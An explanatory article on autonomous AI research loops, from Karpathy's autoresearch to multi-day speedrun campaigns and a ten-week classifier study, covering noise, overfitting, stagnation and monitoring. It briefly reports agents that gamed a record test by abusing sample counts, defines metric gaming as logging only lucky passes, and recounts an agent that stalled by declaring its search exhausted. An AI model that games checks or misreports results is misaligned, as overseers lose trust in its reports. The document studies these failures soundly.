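# Scaling autonomous AI research loops to longer runs and larger codebases

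## How a short research loop works and what changes when it grows

In an autonomous research loop, an AI agent repeatedly proposes a change to code, runs an experiment, reads the result and decides whether to keep the change, without a person approving each step. The agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and read their output. An iteration is one pass through these steps, and a campaign is a series of runs on one problem, often spread over weeks and restarts. The metric is the number the loop tries to improve. It stands in for what the researcher wants, which is usually harder to measure.

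Such loops became widely known in March 2026, when Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, published a small one called autoresearch. Each experiment lasted five minutes, and the agent edited a single file. Other people soon ran similar loops for longer, on more hardware and on other kinds of software. Much of what goes wrong in these larger versions happens because they had to give up features of the small one.

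### Karpathy's autoresearch

The agent in Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) tries to improve the training of a small language model on one GPU, the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI. The training code is a cut-down version of nanochat, Karpathy's codebase for building a ChatGPT-like model cheaply. The project has three main files. `prepare.py` downloads the text, builds the tokenizer (which splits text into the tokens that the model reads) and contains the evaluation code. The agent may not change this file. `train.py` contains the model and the training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it, from the number of layers to the learning rate. `program.md` is the program file, which contains the instructions that the agent reads at the start of a session. The human edits this file and not the Python code.

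An iteration begins when the agent edits `train.py` and starts a training run, which stops after exactly five minutes, excluding startup and compilation. The evaluation code then scores the trained model on validation text, which the model did not train on. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the edit. If not, it restores the earlier version. According to Karpathy's announcement, quoted by Garry's List, successful edits accumulate as commits (saved versions) on a branch in git, the standard version-control system. Git therefore serves as memory, since the tip of the branch is always the best version so far and one command undoes a failure. The program file also forbids the agent to stop on its own. In a passage that Verdent reproduces, it tells the agent not to "pause to ask the human if you should continue", because the human might be asleep.

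The score is validation loss in bits per byte. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that really came next. Summing over the validation text and dividing by its length in bytes, B, gives

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log_2 p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

A lower value is better. The loss is divided by bytes rather than tokens because a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. Loss per token would then rise even if the model were just as good.

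Karpathy gives two reasons for fixing the training time at five minutes. Experiments can be compared with each other whatever the agent changed, and the loop finds the best model that the machine at hand can train in that time. The drawback is that scores from different machines can't be compared. An edit that makes each training step better but slower can also produce a worse result, because fewer steps fit into five minutes.

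### Whether the gains carried over

In early March Karpathy left a private version of the loop running for about two days on nanochat's 12-layer model. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 improvements, or roughly one per 35 experiments. Blockchain News, relaying Karpathy's post, lists some of them: a scaling factor that sharpened the model's attention, regularization for one set of embeddings, wider attention windows, corrected optimizer settings, and better schedules for weight decay. These are repairs and adjustments rather than new ideas about how to train a language model, but the agent found them in code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand.

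A low loss on a 12-layer model after five minutes matters little in itself. nanochat's *Leaderboard* tracks something closer to Karpathy's purpose, the time that eight H100s (Nvidia data-centre GPUs) need to train a model that outscores GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE, a combined measure of 22 evaluations. The agent's changes cut that time by 11% in a 24-layer model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy repeated the run five times and got an average CORE score of 0.2690, compared with 0.2565 for GPT-2. The validation loss was also slightly lower than the previous record's, 0.71808 against 0.71854, even though he had cut the training text per parameter by about 8%.

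So the gains held at twice the depth, on a different metric and when repeated. This is good evidence, but Karpathy tested the changes together, so a few of the 20 may do nothing, or slight harm, at 24 layers. Both models are also tiny by commercial standards. A month earlier, one nanochat setting had failed to transfer to a deeper model. The batch size that suited the 12-layer model was half of what worked best for a 26-layer model, and Karpathy had to write a rule that sets batch size from depth.

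People set the record that the agent beat. A contributor noticed that a different training dataset suited nanochat, and when Karpathy switched to it, the time fell 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. The agent could not have found that gain in the public version of autoresearch, however many iterations it ran, because the dataset is set in the file that it may not edit.

### Sixteen GPUs at once

Karpathy's design leaves the agent idle for most of each five-minute run. The SkyPilot project, which develops an open-source tool for launching jobs across computing clouds, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same task and 16 GPUs. In an eight-hour session that cost under $300, the agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 produced valid results, and reduced the loss from 1.003 to 0.974 bits per byte.

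The extra GPUs changed how the agent searched. With one GPU, it can only search greedily, trying one change at a time and keeping it if it helps. With 16, it ran waves of 10 to 13 experiments, such as three values of weight decay crossed with four learning rates. A grid like this can find two changes that help only in combination, which the greedy search would reject. The agent also tried six model widths in one wave, saw the trend and chose a model twice as wide as the default. SkyPilot estimates that one GPU would have needed about 72 hours to reach the same loss.

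Thirteen of the chips were H100s and three were faster H200s, but nobody had told the agent this. It noticed that identical code scored about 0.005 lower on an H200, because more training steps fitted into the five minutes. From then on it screened ideas on the H100s and reran the best two or three on the H200s.

That 0.005 makes the later progress hard to interpret. From about the 420th experiment onwards, the loss fell by only 0.003, from 0.977 to 0.974, and SkyPilot labels the intermediate figure of 0.975 as an H200 result. Unless the earlier figures also came from H200s, the faster chip alone could account for the difference. SkyPilot also says the wider model was worth more than all the optimizer tuning combined, which is hard to reconcile with its own totals of 0.022 for the first 200 experiments on settings and 0.004 for the architecture phase. SkyPilot reports no larger model trained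 with the winning configuration, so Karpathy's two-day run remains the better evidence that a loop's gains can carry over to larger models.

### What keeps a short loop on course

Testing a bad idea takes only five minutes, and the roughly 210 SkyPilot submissions that yielded no usable result did the search little harm. The agent doesn't need good judgment about which ideas to test, since it can still make progress when 34 out of 35 fail.

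The loop stays simple because the agent makes every decision using one number, and someone outside the loop handles the other tradeoffs. The agent never has to weigh a faster model against messier code or against a change that works at only one size. On the nanochat leaderboard, Karpathy does this when he decides whether to merge a submission. He weighs the speed gained against ugly or bloated code, and he wants changes that generalize to other depths.

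The agent edits one small file. Karpathy says he chose this design because it keeps the scope manageable and lets a person review each change. It also leaves few places where an edit could break something that the metric does not measure.

A language model works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Verdent describes the context window as the state machine in autoresearch, meaning that no separate software keeps track of the search. In a one-night run, a hundred experiments at a line or two each fit in the window beside the whole training script, so the agent can see that it has already tried a lower weight decay three times. After several weeks, or in a codebase of thousands of files, the record no longer fits. The agent or its supervisor must then choose what to write down, and a new session starts with only what the program file and the logs contain.

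### What longer iterations do to feedback

A week is long enough for about 2,000 five-minute experiments. An agent working on Amazon's book recommendations had to wait 9 to 19 hours for each result, which allows only about 9 to 18 experiments a week. The figures in the table are for experiments that run one after another without pauses, with one in 35 succeeding, as in Karpathy's two-day run.

| Length of one experiment | Experiments in a week | Time for five repeats | Expected improvements in a week |
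|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2,016 | 25 minutes | 58 |
| 2 hours | 84 | 10 hours | 2.4 |
| 9 hours | 18 | 45 hours | 0.5 |
| 19 hours | 9 | 95 hours | 0.25 |

At the bottom of the table, a week's work will most likely produce no improvements. The chance of this is about 59% with 9-hour experiments and 77% with 19-hour ones. The success rate is the weak point of this calculation because it depends on how well people have tuned the starting code, and an agent that waits half a day for a result has time to choose its next experiment more carefully. When Belio (2026) ran autoresearch on Red Hat's computing platform, the agent kept 29 of 198 changes, about one in seven. Even that rate would give only one to three improvements a week if each experiment took 9 to 19 hours.

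The column for repeats may matter more. Training is slightly random, so the same code gets different scores on different runs. An agent can check a doubtful result by repeating a five-minute experiment five times in less than half an hour. Five repeats of a 9- to 19-hour experiment take two to four days, so the agent will mostly have to act on a single score that may be due to luck.

More hardware helps with only part of this. Sixteen GPUs can run sixteen experiments or five repeats at once, but each wave still takes 9 to 19 hours, so the agent still gets 9 to 18 chances a week to learn from a result and change its plan.

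### Four ways to lose direction

Metric overfitting means gains on the metric that do not appear on fresh data, at another scale or in real use. It can happen without bad intent. Some gains are real but hold only under the conditions of the test. SkyPilot's agent found that letting the learning rate decay to 3% of its peak sometimes beat 5% on the H100s but consistently did worse on the H200s, where the model trained for more steps. Repetition adds to the problem, because among 700 comparisons on the same validation text, some changes will look better by chance. The usual safeguard is a held-out test, which uses data or tasks kept out of the agent's working material and reserved for checking its results. If the agent sees those scores repeatedly, the test gradually stops being independent.

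Metric gaming means raising the score in a way the researcher would reject. Before the autoresearch record, Karpathy trained the same nanochat configuration seven times and got CORE scores between 0.2512 and 0.2677. Four of the seven runs beat GPT-2. He reported all seven scores and their mean, which was just above GPT-2's score. An agent that retrained a failing configuration until it passed, and logged only the pass, would have gamed the metric. This differs from overfitting because the agent with the 3% learning rate made a legitimate change that generalized badly, whereas retraining changes nothing about the configuration.

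Goal drift occurs when an agent gradually moves away from what it was asked to do. Suppose a researcher wants a model that trains faster, and the agent writes a small program to plot its results. The agent fixes a bug in the program, adds a feature, fixes that, and two days later is spending every iteration on plots. It is no longer working on training speed, even though its scores are accurate and it has broken no rules.

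Stagnation is a stretch in which the agent pursues the right goal by fair means but keeps making small variations that no longer yield real gains. SkyPilot's agent spent its last 210 or so experiments on combinations of learning-rate settings, each of which improved the result by less than 0.0001 bits per byte. SkyPilot thought further progress needed new architectural ideas or longer training, so there were probably gains left to find outside the settings the agent was tuning. At 90 experiments an hour, this stretch took a little over two hours, but it would take eleven weeks if the experiments ran one at a time for nine hours each.

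A falling loss can come from real progress, overfitting or gaming the metric, and a flat one can mean stagnation, drift or a problem with no room left for improvement. A chart of the score does not distinguish these cases, so telling them apart requires looking at what the agent has been doing. At a review point, a person or a second model inspects the run for this purpose and may redirect it.

### Three kinds of growth

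Scaling up a research loop can mean different things. The simplest is a longer run with the same short experiments. Belio's agent worked for 24 hours without human intervention and lowered validation loss by 2.3%, still in five-minute steps. Feedback stays fast in a longer run. The problems are that the history outgrows the context window and that the agent consults the validation data hundreds or thousands of times.

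A loop can also grow by using more computing per experiment. Modal, a cloud-computing company, set Claude Code to work on Parameter Golf, a model-training challenge from OpenAI. In 15 hours the agent ran 113 experiments and used 238 GPU-hours. That is about two GPU-hours per experiment, compared with five minutes on one GPU in Karpathy's design. The run was shorter than Belio's, but each mistake used about 25 times as much computing. As experiments use more computing, the agent needs better reasons for each one it runs.

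A wider search space lets the agent change more, such as a whole codebase instead of one file. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, the company's open-source engine for filling in web-page templates. Willison (2026) reports that dozens of small optimizations together made parsing and rendering 53% faster, with 61% fewer memory allocations. In a later experiment by SkyPilot, an agent read papers and competing projects before trying to speed up language models on ordinary processors. Five of its more than 30 experiments succeeded, in about three hours and for about $29, and two of the five drew directly on code in rival projects and in versions for other chips. Speed is as clear a metric as validation loss, and both tasks produced results quickly. But a template engine can become faster and start producing wrong pages, so the loop also needs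 correctness tests that cover everything the agent is allowed to change.

The three changes can occur separately, as these examples show, but ambitious campaigns tend to combine them. An agent that spends weeks on a large codebase with experiments of several hours no longer has the short loop's quick failures, small file or complete history. It may also lack a single reliable metric.

### Why the question is pressing

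AI companies already rely heavily on AI for their own research. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, placed staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks to measure the effect and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Its central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The estimate is very uncertain. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works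 at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far greater speed-up of the researchers' own labour, maybe tenfold, because testing ideas still takes computing power. METR's main finding concerns well-specified tasks, on which a loop can have a reliable metric. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it is unclear how well the result applies to more complex work.

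## Runs of up to eight days on a model-training record

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible, which gives an agent an unusually clear metric. Keller Jordan based it on nanoGPT, an older training codebase by Karpathy. Some entries have been useful well beyond the contest. One of them introduced Muon, an optimizer, which is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Muon was later used to train the much larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 (METR, April 2026).

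Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, covers 153 runs by 18 models on the speedrun's optimizer track. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and sells computing power, gave each agent eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The agent had to train a 124-million-parameter model to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps (updates of the weights) as possible. It could change the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights and related settings, but not the architecture or the data. The starting code needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600, from a submission the contest had not yet accepted. The agents knew that a better method existed but had no description of it.

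Anthropic's Fable 5 made the longest run, completing 811 experiments in 8.7 days, or about one every 15 minutes. Feedback was still quick, though each experiment used about 25 times as much compute as one in Karpathy's autoresearch. The metric counts steps and ignores time, so a recipe can win even if it makes every step slower.

The program file set out what the agent could edit and what counted as a record. A short prompt told the agent never to stop or ask for input, and Prime Intellect's launcher sent it again whenever the agent got stuck. To claim a record, the agent ran a script that trained its recipe eight times, each with a different seed (the number that determines the random choices in training) that the agent could not change. A verification program accepted the claim if the average loss was below 3.27859. Prime Intellect wrote these rules after agents in earlier runs had abused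 the number of samples to pass the statistical test. A second model also audited every run hourly. After it had produced hundreds of reports without finding any cheating, Prime Intellect switched it off and checked the results itself.

### Results after one day and at the end

The table shows selected results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which lists each model's best run. The gap is the 690 steps between the starting code and the human record. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, appears twice because it ran in two harnesses (a harness is the software that gives a model its tools and memory).

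| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final record | Gap closed | Days | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 | 811 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 | 292 |
| Kimi K3 (Prime Agent) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 | not listed |
| Kimi K3 (Kimi Code) | 3,135 | 2,974 | 45.8% | 5.1 | 713 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 | 427 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 | 963 |
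| Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 26.8% | 2.0 | 213 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,240 | 3,232 | 8.4% | 3.7 | 489 |

Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the following week or so. A one-day test would have missed half of its progress and misjudged some other models too. Opus 4.8 was in tenth place after 24 hours but finished fifth. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, by contrast, seems to have stalled, saving 50 steps on the first day and only eight in the next 2.7 days.

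Running more experiments did not make up for choosing them badly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran more than three times as many experiments as Opus 5, but its best recipe still needed 122 more steps than Opus 5's.

Smaller differences in the table may be luck. Two runs of the same model in the same harness typically ended the first day about 54 steps apart, so Fable 5's 35-step lead over Opus 5 after 24 hours could easily be chance. The 24-hour figures also come from a good run of each model, because Prime Intellect launched at least three runs for most models, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising one. If the results follow a normal distribution, an average difference of 54 steps implies a standard deviation of about 48, and the best of three runs would be about 40 steps ahead of a typical one.

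The final records are even harder to compare, because the long runs were not repeated and differed in length. Several weaker entries, including Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were still running when Prime Intellect compiled the table. The broad ranking is more reliable, because Fable 5 and Opus 5 lead whether the models are compared at equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of output.

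### How noise produces false winners

How far luck can flatter a useless change depends on how much the loss varies between seeds, and the rule for records gives a way to estimate that variation. Prime Intellect set the threshold so that a recipe would have roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing on luck alone. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 3.09 standard deviations below its mean about that often, and averaging eight runs divides the standard deviation of a single run, σ, by the square root of eight. So

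$$\frac{3.28-3.27859}{\sigma/\sqrt{8}}\approx 3.09,\qquad \sigma\approx 0.0013$$

If an agent tries 100 useless changes and trains each of them once, the best will seem to lower the loss by about 0.003, more than twice the margin required for a record. This is because the luckiest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. With 800 useless changes, the best would seem to lower the loss by only about 0.004, but many more changes would score almost as well. If the agent then trained the best change on eight new seeds, the expected improvement would be zero.

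Single runs can also hide real gains. A change that lowers the average loss by 0.001 will still score worse than the baseline's average in about 22% of runs, so an agent that drops every idea after one bad score will discard that share of such improvements. This matters because the records in this contest came from combining many small improvements.

The eight-run test is much stricter than a single run, but a recipe can still pass by chance if agents make enough attempts. Suppose agents make 300 independent claims for recipes whose true loss is exactly 3.28. Each has a 0.1% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. Three hundred claims would be only about two for each of the 153 runs. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Prime Intellect's own harness, reports that Kimi K3 alone obtained 19 validated records in one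 85.5-hour run.

The 26% figure comes from a deliberately harsh case. A recipe with a true loss only 0.0005 above the target would pass about once in 70,000 attempts, and a recipe whose true loss is below the target should pass. A false record also does limited damage, since the next claim must still reach the same loss in fewer steps. The fixed seeds stop an agent from redrawing them until a recipe passes by luck. However, an agent that compares hundreds of recipes on the same seeds could still settle on one that happens to suit them, and only a test on fresh seeds would reveal this.

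METR (2026) found agents making this kind of mistake in July. It set six models to work on another track of the speedrun, where the aim is to reach the target loss in the least time. Every agent logged progress. METR then ran each solution with a claimed improvement at least 40 more times, and the gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. This happened even though both agents had been allowed to score a solution as often as they liked, and METR had told them to confirm promising ones with eight runs.

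### What the stronger agents did

Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models in the August experiment came up with similar ideas but tested them differently. Weaker models abandoned whole families of methods after a bad result on one seed, or took a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Grok 4.5, from xAI, twice lost a useful technique, row normalization, because of scaling bugs it had introduced. Stronger models repeated borderline results on three seeds and used eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it.

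The agents also had a reason to measure the noise themselves, because the estimate in the program file was slightly too large. An agent that trusted it would have wasted computing on unnecessary repeats or dismissed real gains as noise. Agents measured the noise in 62 of about 100 runs, and these runs are concentrated near the top of the results. This doesn't establish that measuring the noise caused the better results, since a more capable model is likely both to measure the noise and to get better results.

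In 42 runs the agent also found, though Prime Intellect had deliberately left it out, that a recipe's loss varies much less between runs on the same seed than between seeds. Comparing two recipes on the same seed therefore cancels out most of the luck, though some noise remains because computation on a GPU is not perfectly repeatable. To detect a real gain of 0.001 at twice its standard error, an agent would need about 14 runs of each recipe on different seeds. On shared seeds it would need only two of each if the remaining noise were 0.0004, a figure chosen for illustration. The method assumes that a lucky seed helps both recipes equally, which is more plausible for a small change than for a new optimizer.

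Good noise estimates help only if the agent also keeps track of which recipe produced each result. A setting that does nothing now may help after the rest of the recipe changes. Opus 5 set a record by retuning β2, which controls how long past gradients influence the optimizer, under a new recipe. When Fable 5 could no longer find gains from single changes, it tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. One retest late in its run saved 31 steps.

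After each successful change, the strongest agents also retested the parts of the recipe and dropped those that had stopped helping. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new form of normalization made them useless. Without this pruning, a recipe accumulates parts that no longer help and that complicate later experiments.

Some agents saved GPU time by testing an idea on a smaller problem first. Kimi K3, running in Claude Code, tried an optimizer called SOAP and got a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for the Muon baseline. It then reproduced the failure on a simple mathematical problem with a known solution, where the updates were almost at right angles to the direction that would reduce the error. Kimi K3 traced this to how its code carried old statistics into a new coordinate system, and fixed the bug. The repaired version reached 3.57 in real training,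 still much worse than Muon, so the agent dropped SOAP.

Such side experiments were more common in Prime Agent, which gives the model a Python session that stays open throughout the run. Karten and colleagues counted them in 18 runs and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro made roughly six times as many per training run in Prime Agent as in Claude Code. Kimi K3 used the session to write a function for launching experiments, and used it to run about ninety screening tests and all 19 of its records. But the choice of harness affected the final records little compared with the noise, so it isn't clear how much these habits helped. A small simulation can also mislead. Kimi K3 optimized part of Muon until it looked almost perfect in simulation, but the loss in real training rose by 0.002.

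### What the agents took from other people

Prime Intellect cut off the internet because of what had happened in an experiment that spring. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, which Prime Intellect published in May 2026, describes how Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 worked on the same track with access to other people's submissions. Over two weeks, the two agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus reached 2,930 steps, when the human record was 2,990.

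That record relied heavily on the work of human contestants. A central part of it, a variant of Muon called Contra-Muon, came from a public submission. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions after starting, and Claude found this one only because it had stopped working and checked again when relaunched. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty test, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

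In the first round of the same experiment, the agents gave up on the SOAP optimizer. Prime Intellect suspected this was too early, because the agents often tested new optimizers without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate. Both of the best recipes in the last round used SOAP for part of the model. Pruning was also rare, at about 5% of all runs, but one thorough round of it, with some retuning, saved Claude about 20 steps.

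People intervened about 100 times in the May experiment. Most interventions were checks on what the agent was doing, but some changed the course of the run. Both agents thought their instructions were to beat 3,500 steps, and someone had to explain that they should keep improving after each record. Claude also stopped repeatedly and was idle for about 22 hours of its first run. Once, it declared the search exhausted and waited two and a half hours until a person told it to continue. In August, the launcher automatically resent the prompt to keep the agent going.

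Codex rarely stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. It relied heavily on its written notes, which helped it recover after its context window filled up. Prime Intellect thought the notes also kept Codex from changing direction, because once it had settled on a line of work, it kept documenting and extending that work. A monitoring agent was supposed to make such problems easier to see, but it once reported Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex had already reached 2,949. The monitor had missed the better run, which Codex had not yet committed to git, even though it counted uncommitted work by Opus.

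Prime Intellect judged the agents slightly more creative without internet access, but no run in August produced a fundamentally new method. All the winning ingredients resembled ones in published research. Many of these were presumably in the models' training data, so closing 81.7% of the gap is better evidence that the agents are good at choosing, combining and testing known ideas than that they can invent new ones. Prime Intellect could not tell whether the lack of novelty reflects a limit of the models or the narrowness of the task. It is also not strongly convinced that methods found this way would work in training large models.

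### Extra time for people and for agents

The August experiment had no human control group, so the main source for a direct comparison of how people and agents use extra time is an older study, *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, METR, 2024). It collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts at seven research-engineering tasks. Each person or agent received a working solution, a machine with one to six H100s and a way to score improvements. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

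The 32 hours were split across separate attempts and only the best one counted, so they do not show what one person would do in four uninterrupted days. The agents, built on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but most of these solutions did no better than the starting code. Fable 5 clearly improved on that pattern by making progress after its first day. It is unknown whether a person would have progressed faster over the same eight days.

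In Intology's *NanoGPT-Bench* (2026), Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch recovered only 9.3% of the progress that people had made on the speedrun. According to Prime Intellect, the agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100s, without the internet, to match five months of human work. They spent most of their compute tuning numerical settings. Claude Code and autoresearch reasoned more often about algorithmic changes but tended not to implement them. The 9.3% and Fable 5's 81.7% measure progress towards different records from different starting points, so the difference between them does not measure how much the models improved.

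METR's speedrun test more closely measures what an agent can add to work that people have already optimized heavily. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 90 seconds before the agents began. METR gave each agent up to five days, 32 H100s and $10,000 for computing and model use. After repeated testing, Opus 4.8's final solution was about 1.5% faster than the starting code, and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster. On Prime Intellect's track, Opus 4.8 had reduced the number of steps by 8%. Time and steps are different measures, but the starting point probably explains much of the gap, since Prime Intellect's agents began from code that people already knew how to improve by a fifth.

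The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes for METR and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by examining how long each training step took. He rejected changes that worked only because they were tuned to the exact target loss, such as freezing part of the model once the loss came within about 0.001 of it. Much of the rest was "fiddling with knobs", in his words, and less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 had produced about 650 variants, most of them new combinations of the same few settings.

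METR also tried to compare the agents' cost with that of human work. In interviews, two leading contestants estimated that they had spent about 140 hours on six contributions, which together made training 9.8% faster. They spent most of that time on ideas that failed. Using these interviews and a model's estimates for other contributions, METR estimated that a 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human labor. It then calculated an expenditure horizon for each agent, the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

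These figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 in human work, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR thinks its setup wasted money, because the agents had constant access to 32 GPUs and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. A cheaper setup would have given better value for money, but METR doubts that the agents would have achieved larger speedups with it.

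### A later test with GPT-6 Astra

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) tested Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Karpathy's autoresearch task with nine goals, one of which was to reach a set validation loss in the fewest updates. Each search had 100 experiments of up to ten minutes on one GPU. The starting code needed 761 updates to reach that loss. The best search with Opus 5 reduced this to 267, and the best with GPT-6 Astra to 302. A conventional tuning program, which could adjust only a predefined list of settings, reduced it to 753. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from changes outside that list.

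These reductions are far larger than those in the speedrun, partly because the agents could also change the model's architecture and began with less polished code. The simplest harness, a greedy search like that of autoresearch, came second overall with both models and beat several elaborate systems. Weaker harnesses tended to stop improving early. Every experiment used the same seed, so small differences between harnesses may be luck, but the drop from 761 updates to about 300 is too large to be luck.

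Chen and colleagues also checked whether the discoveries held up in longer training. They gave the findings from all nine goals to a new search, which could combine and modify them, and trained the resulting model for an hour instead of ten minutes. Its loss on held-out text was 0.9112 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295 for a reference model of essentially the same size. Many of the ideas again resembled existing research, though some agents implemented them differently. One search for a smaller model, for example, produced a design that reuses the same layers several times, which other researchers were already studying.

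## Ten weeks with one agent designing an image classifier

Experiments on the speedrun took minutes, and a claimed record had to pass an eight-run test. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, August 2026) describes a loop with slower feedback and no routine repeats. The two researchers, at University College Dublin, had a single agent work on the design of an image classifier for about ten weeks. The agent tested roughly 100 changes one after another and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. The median training run took two and a half hours, and the longest took six days. The paper is about how the agent behaved, and the classifier is a by-product.

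### The problem and the loop

A vision transformer is an image classifier built on attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate parts of its input to each other. It usually cuts a picture into square patches and compares them, so that a patch showing an ear can affect how the model processes a patch of fur. The model also represents the picture as a stack of channels, each of which maps where one learned feature, such as a texture, appears. *XCiT* (El-Nouby, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes a model whose attention compares channels instead of patches, which takes much less computation for large pictures.

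Safdar and Saadeldin wanted to know how good a classifier could get with no attention between patches. The agent had to rely on attention between channels, plus convolutions (small filters that combine neighbouring points) to move information across the picture. Most published advice concerns attention between patches, so the agent could not follow a known design, and its intuitions were likely to be partly wrong. One that it corrected was that channel attention should be split into several parallel "heads", as attention in transformers normally is. The agent tried this twice, lost 1.13 and 0.36 percentage points of accuracy, and stayed with a single head.

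The agent started each iteration by reading its research log. It then proposed a change to one variable, wrote down the reason, edited the settings or code, checked the model's size and submitted one job to a shared computing cluster. It ended its turn there, and a small script prompted it again when the job finished. As in autoresearch, the agent kept a change only if the new model scored higher than the best model so far, which the researchers call the champion. The score was accuracy on the validation images. Queueing and training took up about 90% of the ten weeks.

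The researchers allowed only one experiment at a time, so that each result would have one possible cause. They also required every log entry to follow a fixed template with the motivation, the exact change, the budget and the result. When they briefly dropped the template to save tokens, the agent's decisions got worse.

### Quick gains, then a plateau

The work moved through progressively harder sets of photographs, from CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and then ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and larger pictures. Safdar and Saadeldin decided when to move to the next set. They count three phases but split the first in two because they gave the agent new tools partway through. The table covers the changes with a recorded result.

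| Phase | Images | Parameters | Changes kept | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | up to 6 million | 15 of 42 | 69.67% | 95.10% |
| 1b | CIFAR-10 | about 6 million | 8 of 21 | 95.10% | 96.59% |
| 2 | CIFAR-100 | 22 million | 10 of 31 | 81.34% | 83.37% |
| 3 | ImageNet-1K | 22 to 27 million | 2 of 17 | 77.65% | 77.91% |

The agent's first change added a feedforward layer, a small network that processes the output of attention, to each attention block. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.67% to 91.08%, which was 79.5% of the agent's total gain on that dataset. Nearly all transformers have such layers, and the agent only had to change a setting to switch them on, so the size of the gain mostly reflects how weak the starting model was.

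The agent kept four of its first six changes and five of the next seven, which were mainly adjustments to the training procedure. Then it kept only six of the next 29. Those six added 0.99 points in total, of which 0.68 came from a single experiment that switched off two techniques that blend training images together.

In phase 1b, with new tools, the agent removed 30% of the remaining errors in 21 experiments, compared with 17% in the 29 experiments before. A flat stretch can occur even when an agent searches well, because gains shrink as a model runs out of errors to fix. Here, though, there was still room to improve at the same model size, and the agent had not found those improvements by adjusting settings. This is stagnation in the sense used here. The agent did not recognize it, and Safdar and Saadeldin had to end it.

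Some of the recorded progress is probably noise. Of the 35 changes the agent kept, 13 raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points or less. The smallest gains on CIFAR-10 were 0.01 points, or one image in its standard test set of 10,000. The research brief suggested checking how much results varied between random seeds, but the agent never proposed doing so. If the agent keeps a useless change because of a lucky score, the change clutters the code and also raises the score the next change must beat, so the agent may reject a small but real improvement.

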